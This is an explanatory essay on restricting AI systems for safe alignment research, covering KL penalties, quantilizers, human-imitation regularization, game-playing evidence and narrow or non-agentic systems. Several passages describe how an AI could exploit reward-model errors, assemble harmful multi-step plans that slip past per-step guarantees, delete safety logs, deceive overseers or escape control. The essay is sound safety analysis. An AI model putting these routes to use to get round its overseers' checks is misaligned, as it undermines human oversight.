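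Suppose the chance that the error in an answer's reward is larger than t is 1/t². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. A system that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average reward by at least about 10, with a divergence from the reference of only 0.08 nats. Errors above a million occur in one answer in a trillion. If the system instead gives those answers once in 100,000 times, its average reward still rises by about 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. By using rarer and rarer errors, a system can gain any amount of reward with almost no divergence. It would be no more useful than the reference, because it would behave the same way nearly all the time.

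If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, answers keep improving as the penalty is relaxed. Kwa and colleagues tested two then-current open reward models, and both seemed light-tailed. They also searched for unusual inputs with high rewards, but the best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They still expect that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors, since many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed.

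The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. If rewards run from 0 to R, the formula for the best system implies that no answer can become more than exp(R ÷ β) times as likely as it was under the reference. With a maximum reward of 10 and a β of 2, the limit is about 148 times. The drawback is that an excellent idea and a revolutionary one can both get the maximum reward, so the system has no incentive to prefer the revolutionary one.

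*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. It proves that this keeps the reward from growing without limit for some kinds of heavy-tailed error, though a limited reward doesn't guarantee that the answers are good.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a method with a clearer guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a trusted source of actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks these actions by how useful they seem and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, this is pure imitation. As q approaches 0, the quantilizer comes closer to always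 choosing the highest-ranked action that people might take.

A quantilizer chooses any given action at most 1/q times as often as the source does. Let S(a) be the probability that the source chooses action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does, and c(a) the harm the action causes, which is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [S(a) ÷ q] c(a) = (1 ÷ q) × Σ S(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most the source's expected harm divided by q. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee can choose actions that rank higher on average. The guarantee requires that no action become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the source, and the quantilizer already raises the top-ranked actions to that limit.

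Suppose one research proposal in 1,000 from a group of trusted experts is excellent, and someone can rank the proposals perfectly. A quantilizer with q set to 0.001 picks at random from the top 0.1% of proposals, so every pick will be excellent. If one in a million of the experts' proposals would lead to a disaster, the chance of disaster from each pick is at most one in 1,000. But if one in 1,000 would lead to a disaster, the limit is 1, so all the top-ranked proposals might be disastrous. This worst case is plausible because a very powerful proposal could be both highly ranked and dangerous.

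The experts' rate of disaster is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, developers would need to see about three million proposals without a disaster.

Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, because it chooses any given answer at most n times as often as the source. The decline in quality that Gao and colleagues measured can therefore happen even when the guarantee holds. A limit on KL divergence is weaker because it can still let a rare answer become far more likely. In the example of heavy-tailed errors, 0.08 nats was enough to make a one-in-a-million answer 10,000 times more likely. A quantilizer could increase the probability of a disastrous answer that much only if q were 0.0001 or less.

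The proof assumes that everything the ranking leaves out is harmful or neutral. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if unranked effects can also be very good. Suppose half of the experts' proposals have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. On average the experts do no harm, but if the costly proposals happen to rank higher, a quantilizer with a q of 0.5 will choose only those. This could happen in alignment research, where publishing an idea might greatly help safety or greatly speed up the development of dangerous AI. When unranked effects can be very good or very bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because it keeps the hidden benefits along with the costs. In Carey's tests on three simple simulated tasks, quantilizers avoided the worst cheating but clearly beat imitation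 in only one.

### Many steps in a row

A quantilizer that makes each decision in a research project separately may lose most of its guarantee. If the harms from each step add up, the limit is still the source's total harm divided by q. But some harms depend on a combination of steps. For example, an AI could write a program in small pieces that each look ordinary but together give an outsider access to the laboratory's computers. The source might produce each piece fairly often but almost never produce the whole combination. The quantilizer can make the dangerous piece 1/q times as likely at each step, so it can make the combination (1/q)ᵀ times as likely over T steps.

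Suppose that q is 0.1 and that the source's expected harm over the whole project is one in a million:

| Steps in the project | Limit on harm if the steps' harms add up | Limit on harm if it depends on the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 100,000 | No guarantee |

The quantilizer could instead rank whole plans and choose once, which restores the original limit but leaves much less room for improvement. Choosing from the top 0.1% of whole plans is about as selective as choosing from the better half of the options at each of ten steps, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For a plan with 100 steps, it is only as selective as rejecting the worst 7% of options at each step. A single choice also means the plan has to cover in advance every result the experiments might produce.

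### When the trusted source is itself a model

Developers can't ask people for the probability of every possible action, so they would use a model that imitates people. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), this can undo the protection that comes from keeping an AI close to human behaviour. Training ensures that the imitator assigns probability to what people do, but not that it rules out what they would never do. Suppose people never delete a safety log, but the imitator gives this a 1% chance. A system that deletes the log 1% of the time then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people. A quantilizer has the same problem, because its guarantee depends on how much harm the imitator would do, not on how much people would do.

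Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap matters most in new situations. When something happens that never happened in the training data, a careful imitator must give some probability to people responding with a simple rule, such as "do whatever gets the most reward". If it takes 20 bits to describe the rule and the event that triggers it, the imitator should give the rule a probability of roughly 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. A system could then switch to the rule, which would add about 14 nats to its divergence from the imitator. Continuing to follow the rule would add almost nothing, because the imitator would soon assign a high probability to more of the same behaviour. This is true however cautious the people in the training data were, and more data hardly helps, since there will always be simple events that haven't happened yet.

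The proof concerns an ideal reasoner that no computer could run, so the researchers tested parts of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model of the time. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarding it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. In each conversation, the agent had a total allowance of 10 or 20 nats for diverging from Mixtral. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. After a few silent turns, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so the agent used hardly any more of its allowance. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

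This failure was harmless, and Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the full problem. But it shows that a small average divergence per word can be misleading. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the agent was silent at least as often, so developers should limit the total divergence.

One proposed solution is a more cautious imitator. It considers several models of the people it imitates, all of which fit the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If three models put the chance of deleting a log at 2%, 1% and 0%, the imitator puts it at 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as one of the models is correct, a system that stays close to the cautious imitator is at least as close to the real people. These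 requests become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to build an efficient version.

### How far beyond human quality

An AI whose every proposal was as good as an expert's best in 1,000 would be an extraordinary researcher, even though an expert might have made each proposal. How good the proposals really are depends on how selective the system is and on how well the ranking reflects their true quality. Suppose the quality of experts' proposals follows a bell curve. The table shows how far the average chosen proposal lies above the experts' average, in standard deviations:

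| What the quantilizer chooses from | Perfect ranking | Ranking with a correlation of 0.5 with true quality | Possible increase in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1,000 times |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1,000,000 times |

A perfect judge who chooses from the top thousandth of proposals gets better ones than a mediocre judge who chooses from the top millionth, and the perfect judge's guarantee is 1,000 times stronger. Better judgement can therefore raise quality without weakening the guarantee. The bell curve may understate what selection can achieve, because the best research ideas may be far better than the merely excellent ones. But a judge would have to recognize those ideas, which are likely to look the strangest.

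The KL penalty involves a similar trade-off. Choosing from the top one in 1,000 ideas means a divergence of 6.9 nats, and choosing from the top one in a million means 13.8. If the reward can't identify the better ideas, the extra divergence brings no benefit or does harm. Cohen and colleagues expect that staying close to human behaviour would rule out the very best performance but still allow "decently-superhuman performance".

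An AI that only imitates humans doesn't need a judge while it runs, but somebody would still have to find the few excellent ideas among the many ordinary ones that a large group of imitators would produce.

Developers can go further by treating the improved system as the new reference and training it again. Ackermann and colleagues tried this on a summarization task, and a one-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% under an ordinary KL penalty. They also show that, in theory, ten rounds with a β of 1 give the same result as one round with a β of 0.1. So the system can move far from human behaviour even when every round looks cautious. Before each new round, someone has to judge whether the current system is still fit to be the reference, and this gets harder as its ideas become less like people's.

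## What games show about restricted training

Games let researchers measure directly how much a restriction reduces performance. A program trained under the restriction can play hundreds of games against one trained without it, and the results give each a rating. On the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 400 means winning about ten in eleven. Most of the experiments concern whether a program learns from human play, starts from it or stays close to it.

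### AlphaGo with and without human games

Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, so a program can't check every possibility. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a DeepMind team trained a network on 30 million positions from games between people. It predicted the human move in 57% of new positions. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

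The full AlphaGo program also ran a search, trying out possible continuations before choosing a move. In that search, the network that only imitated people suggested better moves than the stronger copy did. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Anthropic's automated researchers had a similar weakness, settling on the same few ideas when nobody gave them different starting points. However, AlphaGo was better at judging who was winning when it used a network that had learned from the stronger copy's games.

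In 2017, DeepMind removed the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which knew only the rules and began with random moves. Training pushed its network towards the moves that its own search preferred. A better network then made the search stronger, which in turn gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, had the highest rating in DeepMind's comparison:

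| Program | Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Started from them | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Started from them | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Started from them, with a newer design | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

The gap of 1,446 points between AlphaGo Zero and the program that beat Lee overstates how much starting from human games weakens a program, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test, two improvements to the design added about 600 points each. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's design and training method but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, though Master also used features that people had designed by hand, so the human games may not explain the whole difference. Starting from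 human games didn't confine Master to human level, since it had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Learning only from human games was much more limiting. The researchers trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's purely to imitate people, and it predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves. The self-taught network predicted only 49.0% after three days, but it was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting from random moves. The human-trained network may have lost partly because it had learned from amateurs.

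Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger systems than learning from human experts can. Master's record supports the narrower conclusion that human expertise did little harm as a starting point, but that a program that learned only from it was much weaker.

### Move 37

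The best-known example of a machine going beyond human expertise is a move the earlier AlphaGo played in its match against Lee in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Strong players usually avoided this so early in a game because it lets the opponent take solid territory below. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake, but the stone proved valuable later and AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind's researchers said the network trained on human games had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

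AlphaGo found Move 37 even though that network was guiding its search. At each step, the search tries the move with the highest sum of its estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to

human probability ÷ (1 + number of times the search has tried the move)

Suppose two moves have the same estimated value, but people choose one half the time and the other once in 10,000 times. The search gives the unusual move the larger bonus only after trying the popular one about 5,000 times. If the unusual move then leads to good results, its estimated value rises and the search keeps returning to it. Human habits delay the discovery of such a move, but a long enough search can still find it.

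A tighter restriction could have prevented the move. A quantilizer with q set to 0.001 would play a one-in-10,000 move at most 10% of the time, however good it was. Farquhar and colleagues expected that MONA would struggle to find the move, and the commentators' first reactions also support this.

How much this matters depends on how much of a program's strength comes from such moves, which one famous example can't show. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. DeepMind (2017) described its creative moves as surpassing those AlphaGo had played against Lee. But AlphaGo Zero also used much ordinary Go knowledge that it had learned on its own.

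### Agreement with human moves

If superhuman play means abandoning human play, a program's moves should match people's increasingly often until it reaches human level, and less often after that. The available data only partly support some commentators' claim that AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero followed this pattern.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested versions of Leela, an open chess program based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, from different stages of its training. They measured how often each version chose the same move as the human player in online games between people rated about 1100 to 1900. From the weakest version to the strongest, the highest agreement with any rating group was 26.3%, 31.4%, 37.1%, 40.2% and 46.0%. They also tested Stockfish, a leading chess program, while limiting how far ahead it could look. As they relaxed the limit,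 its agreement fell from 39.1% to 35.4%, then rose to 41.1%.

Neither program's agreement with human moves fell at the highest strengths tested, although those versions played far better than the people they were compared with. In Go, the larger and stronger AlphaGo Zero network predicted 51.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the smaller one. Agreement might still fall in stronger programs, but there is no evidence of that in these figures.

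Agreement can keep rising because many good moves are good for reasons that people understand, such as recapturing a piece. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero judged positions by things chess players care about, at first mainly which pieces each side had, and only later subtler matters such as king safety.

Disagreement with human players is also a poor measure of superhuman insight. The strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish chose the same move in only 47% of positions, so Leela agreed with another superhuman program about as often as with amateurs. Many positions presumably have several good moves, so a move that differs from a person's isn't necessarily better.

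The rise and fall does appear when a program begins as an imitator and gradually gets more freedom. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took networks that imitated people and added a search like AlphaGo's. They multiplied the bonus for human-like moves by a constant. A large constant keeps the program close to human play, while a small one lets the estimated value of each move decide. The search tried 50 continuations per move, with these results:

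| Constant | Agreement with chess players rated 1900 | Agreement with Go professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without search | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

A little search made the programs more like people, probably because strong players plan ahead and the imitators had not fully learned to. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search reduced agreement with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the search settings. The benefit may also be small for better imitators. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), adding search raised agreement only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

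### What a little search adds

The same experiments show that a program can become much stronger while staying close to human play. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games between the imitator and the version with search at each setting. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of the games and also predicted human moves better. At those settings, a developer choosing between the two programs would not have to trade strength for human-like play.

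The experiment didn't compare the human-like programs with the best unrestricted ones, so it doesn't measure how much weaker the restriction made them. It also used too little search to find anything like Move 37. With 50 continuations, the search would rarely try a move that people choose once in 10,000 times, unless the popular moves turned out badly. The improvement must therefore have come mostly from choosing better among moves that people might well have played. This is encouraging for alignment research if good researchers already consider most of the right ideas but often choose badly among them.

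### Imitating weak and strong players

How well pure imitation works, with no search to correct it, seems to depend on who is being imitated. Zhang and colleagues trained separate chess models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models saw only the written moves and the result of each game, not the rules or the board. When they nearly always chose the move they assigned the highest probability, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

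Most of the gain came from a few positions, where following the majority avoided serious mistakes. If the model had reproduced the players' whole mix of good and bad moves, its expected result would have been their average, which can't be higher than the best player's.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes alone don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger players' moves varied less. The researchers also caution that the model only removed errors, so its results are not evidence that imitation can produce solutions that a human expert could not.

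Other imitators show the same pattern at higher ratings. According to Jacob and colleagues, the weakest models in a family of chess imitators called Maia seem to play better than the people they copy. The strongest, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. In Go, pure imitators trained on the games of top players reached only a middling expert level.

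This counts against the plan to build an alignment researcher by imitation alone. Such a system would have to match top human experts, and in these games imitation fell behind as the players it copied got stronger. A system that copied many ordinary researchers might outperform all of them by avoiding their individual mistakes, but one that copied the best researchers could lose some of the planning that makes them good.

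### Diplomacy

In a contest between two players, a program that trains against itself can in principle learn a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever its opponent does. Learning such a strategy is harder when players need to cooperate. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They can support each other's attacks, and a player who gets no help rarely wins. Researchers often use a version without conversation, in which players have to show their intentions through their moves.

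*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that people use only some of the conventions for cooperating, of which there may be countless. A program that invents its own can cooperate badly with people, just as a program that invented a language would be unlikely to arrive at English. The researchers therefore trained two versions of an agent called Diplodocus through self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from human play.

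Four agents played against 62 people in a 200-game Diplomacy tournament. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. A player's score depended on how many supply centres each player held at the end, and an equal share would be 14.3%.

| Agent | How it used human games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger pull towards human play in training | 27% | 1 |
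| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker pull for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

DORA's method had achieved superhuman results in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so its difficulty probably came from having more players to deal with rather than from a general lack of skill. Starting from human games wasn't enough to fix this. In games among programs, an agent that started from human play but wasn't penalized for departing from it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28–29% for the Diplodocus agents. AlphaGo Master did very well after starting from human games because its opponents' habits mattered much less in Go.

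The tournament averages for the top three agents are uncertain by about four points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended some of the first 80 or so games too early. But three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose one version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

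Diplodocus's success is stronger evidence for the value of understanding human behaviour than for the value of imitating it. During play, it modelled other players as staying fairly close to human behaviour but let its own moves depart from it much more. The KL penalty on its own moves was so small that a gain of about 0.1 percentage points in expected score could offset choosing a move that people play once in 10,000 times over one they nearly always play. At the strictest setting used for other players, the gain would have to be about 92 percentage points.

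Jacob and colleagues tested a firmer restriction, which pulled an agent's own moves towards human play. At one setting, their agent predicted human moves as well as an imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that imitator. At a looser setting, it scored about 5% more than search with no such pull. The restriction improved performance in this case because the agent was playing with others that behaved like people.

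Some alignment research resembles Diplomacy because an AI has to explain its results, follow a team's methods and anticipate what its colleagues will do. Staying close to human behaviour may therefore make it more useful. Finding out how a neural network works is more like Go, since the answer doesn't depend on what people expect.

### Chess without search

Developers could instead limit how much computation an AI does before it acts. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter network to choose chess moves without searching through possible continuations. The network estimates how good each legal move is and plays the one with the highest estimate. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

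The network learned this ability from Stockfish 16, a superhuman chess engine. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the value of every legal move by searching ahead, so that the network could learn from these estimates and play without searching. Stockfish produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken a single computer more than 24 years to compute one at a time.

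The network still played worse than its teacher, Stockfish. Against other programs, it was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2713, a gap at which the network would be expected to score about 8% against Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, AlphaZero's rating fell by 478 points when it used only its network for judging positions, without search, and the rating of a version of Leela fell by 440. These are large losses, although a program can lose that much and still beat nearly everyone.

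Someone could try the same approach in alignment research by using the judgements of an AI that plans very well to train one with little ability to plan. This is safe in chess because Stockfish only plays chess. But a teacher for alignment research might be the kind of system that the restriction was meant to avoid, and its student could inherit its mistakes along with its ability.

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a Leela network that already plays at a near-superhuman level without search. The combined model, QUEEN, writes an explanation of the position and then recommends a move. To improve it, the researchers had it analyse the positions after its most promising moves, combine those analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and learn to produce that explanation directly.

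After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 and well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071. A model required to explain its moves can therefore play very well, though perhaps not as well as the network underneath. The tests measured move quality, puzzle success and how coherent another language model judged the explanations to be. They didn't establish whether an explanation gives the real reason for a move, so the experiment doesn't show that a system can be superhuman, readable and faithful at once.

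### Superhuman programs with simple weaknesses

High average strength doesn't guarantee reliability. Researchers have trained programs to beat KataGo, an open Go program that is far stronger than any person, and these opponents won nearly all their games despite being weak enough to lose to amateurs. One strategy was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, and then to surround KataGo's ring. KataGo often didn't defend the ring until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur learned the strategy and used it to win without a computer's help during the games. Training KataGo on such positions helped, but researchers found new variations that still worked. KataGo's rating didn't reflect the weakness because ordinary opponents don't play this way. Keeping KataGo close to human play might not have helped, since human games contain few of these positions. The number of rating points a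 program loses under a restriction is therefore weak evidence about whether it has become more reliable, and in alignment research one overlooked weakness could matter more than many good results.

### What games cannot show

In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program can't earn a reward by making a bad game look good. This gives unrestricted training an advantage it would often lack in research, where part of its apparent gain could come from exploiting the overseer's mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues likewise used an exact rule to check answers to mathematics problems, and found that a KL penalty brought no benefit. Results from games therefore overstate how much restriction would reduce performance in research.

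Restricted programs also benefit from a game's exact result. The search that improved programs trained to imitate humans relied on estimates learned from which side had won. A restricted AI researcher would have to rely on less certain judgements, so it might improve on imitation by less than these programs did, even if the unrestricted alternative also performed worse.

Games also exaggerate the disadvantages of restriction, because winning a game harms nobody. A strange plan in Go has no side effects, but one in a laboratory might damage the equipment or help an AI escape its overseers' control. The ratings reflect the gains from such plans but not the harm that a restriction could prevent. A Go program can also safely lose millions of practice games. An AI that learned from experiments in the world would have fewer chances to make mistakes, which would reduce the advantage of unrestricted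 training.

Results from games understate how much restriction can reduce performance, because a search has to consider only a small number of moves. An imitator can give some probability to every legal move in chess or Go, so a search can consider even very unusual ones. Diplomacy has too many combinations of orders to list, but the agents did well by considering at most 30 likely options for each player. In research, the best idea may be one that no person would have written down, and a system that chooses among likely human proposals would never test it. This matters little for repairing a known fault when many ordinary methods might work, but it could matter a great deal if aligning a superintelligence requires a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

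## Narrow systems and systems that do not pursue goals

Go programs are superhuman but harmless, partly because they know nothing except Go. Developers could seek the same protection in research by restricting a system's breadth, meaning the range of subjects it knows about or tasks it can do. They could also restrict its agency, meaning how far it chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. These restrictions are easy to confuse, but a system can have one without the other:

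| | Predicts or answers | Acts to reach a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A program that predicts the shapes of proteins | A Go program |
| **Broad** | A model that has only learned to predict text | A model that spends a day running experiments |

A Go program plans far ahead and chooses moves to win, but it can't represent anything beyond the board. A pure text predictor has learned a great deal about persuasion, computer security and how people oversee AI, but nobody has trained it to pursue goals. That makes it safer than an agent with the same knowledge, but only while people use it as a predictor, because a short program that carries out the commands it writes can turn it into an agent. Even as a predictor, it can continue a fraudster's letter convincingly.

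### Narrow tasks and narrow knowledge

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than as a single mind with goals, which is the usual picture. Each service would deliver a bounded result, using bounded resources, in bounded time. A translation service, for example, would translate a document using a fixed amount of computing, then stop. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" in his phrase "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Together the services could do whatever a general intelligence could, including AI research. They would produce agents, among other things, but no agent would be in charge.

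In alignment research, one service might search the literature, another design an experiment, a third run it and a fourth look for mistakes. People would decide what to ask for next. None of the services would have a long-term project of its own to protect, and people could test each one separately.

However, a narrow task can require broad knowledge. Translating a novel takes some understanding of people, and reviewing a test for deception takes some understanding of deception. If developers use one broad model for all four services, the copies may share the same blind spots, and only the surrounding software separates them. People or another service must also combine the results. People would limit the speed of the whole system, while a planning service would make the collection start to resemble the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

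*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes restricting what a system knows. Developers would train a "STEM AI" only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect the network to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. The main purpose is to keep it from modelling people, since a system without a model of its overseers' beliefs would have difficulty deceiving them.

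Hubinger also wanted safe systems to be useful, and he listed three ways they might reduce the danger from AI. They could show how to build safe advanced AI, help with alignment research, or give their owners a decisive advantage to use in reducing the risk. STEM AI seems better suited to inventing powerful technology than to alignment research, because much of that research concerns what people want and how a system might mislead them.

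### Protein science as a test of breadth

Narrow systems can perform extremely well. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a blind contest in 2020, its predictions for most of the proteins were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements, which no person could have achieved by studying the sequences. AlphaFold does this without any knowledge of people, which the task does not require.

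General models are now moving into the same field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, although success depends heavily on the choice of targets. In a second test, the general models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound.

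General models did better in some of OpenAI's computer tests, as a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), sets out:

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

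The 43.7% came from an unreleased model, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that task. OpenAI also warned that the models might have memorized some of the test material. They remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's speciality.

Restricting a system's breadth therefore doesn't have to reduce its performance within its field. But AlphaFold can't take a request in ordinary language, suggest how two proteins might interact and write a program to explore the idea, as OpenAI's model did for one of its targets. A researcher can do more with a general model and several narrow tools than with either alone, but is then no longer relying only on narrow systems.

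AlphaFold also had well over 100,000 measured structures to learn from. A comparable tool for alignment might predict from a network's internal activity whether the network is scheming, but nobody has a large collection of advanced systems known to be scheming or known not to be.

Some "specialised" models still have broad knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, OpenAI tuned GPT-Rosalind for biology, and it outperformed several earlier general models in OpenAI's own tests. But tuning a general model to be better at biology doesn't remove its knowledge of other subjects.

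### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a subject by leaving it out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents containing knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models knew much less about the subject, and tests of unrelated abilities showed no loss.

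The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on texts about biological threats. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times the resistance that existing methods provided when applied after pretraining. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, but only has to undo the refusal in a model that was merely trained to refuse, because that model still contains the knowledge.

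Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. This is a serious gap for a research system with internet access. Developers could also use this behavior to their advantage by keeping a subject out of the model's permanent knowledge and supplying a few documents when a task required them.

The results are encouraging for STEM AI, but biological weapons are unusually easy to filter out. The dangerous details appear mostly in specialised texts, and a model can write good software without them. Knowledge of human motives, by contrast, appears in nearly every novel, news story and online argument. A filter strict enough to remove it would leave little ordinary language to learn from. A capable system might still infer some of it from what remained, as Bostrom's imagined superintelligence did from facts about peptides.

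A further problem is that an AI doing alignment research needs much of the knowledge that would most help it deceive its developers. To design tests for deception, it has to know how developers train AIs, what their tests look like, how monitors work and which lies people tend to believe. Developers could remove nearly all its knowledge of biological weapons with little effect on its work, but removing all its knowledge of deception and AI training would make it much worse at safety research.

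### The argument that advisers lose to agents

If an AI that does alignment research has to be broad, restricting its agency looks more promising than narrowing it. Holden Karnofsky once suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would work best, but the tool displays the result, while the agent takes the action. Karnofsky thought such a tool might help so much with AI safety that earlier theories about it would no longer matter.

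Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents. The argument has four main premises:

1. People want results, and advice is only a substitute for them.
2. A person who has to approve each action slows the system down.
3. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose not to act.
4. Choosing what to examine, what to learn from and what to try makes a system more intelligent.

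The first premise is about markets. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that current developers build agents because their customers want them. A laboratory could still use a tool for its own safety research, where it has no customers to lose, but it would have to maintain a separate system or use its best commercial model with fewer powers.

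For the second premise, Branwen uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a round of research takes ten hours, including one hour for human approval. If AI makes the other nine hours 100 times faster, the round takes 1.09 hours, which is about nine times faster. No further improvement in the AI can make it more than ten times faster. The human check can also become harmful. By about 2007, more and more wins in chess contests between human-program teams came from the opposing human's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

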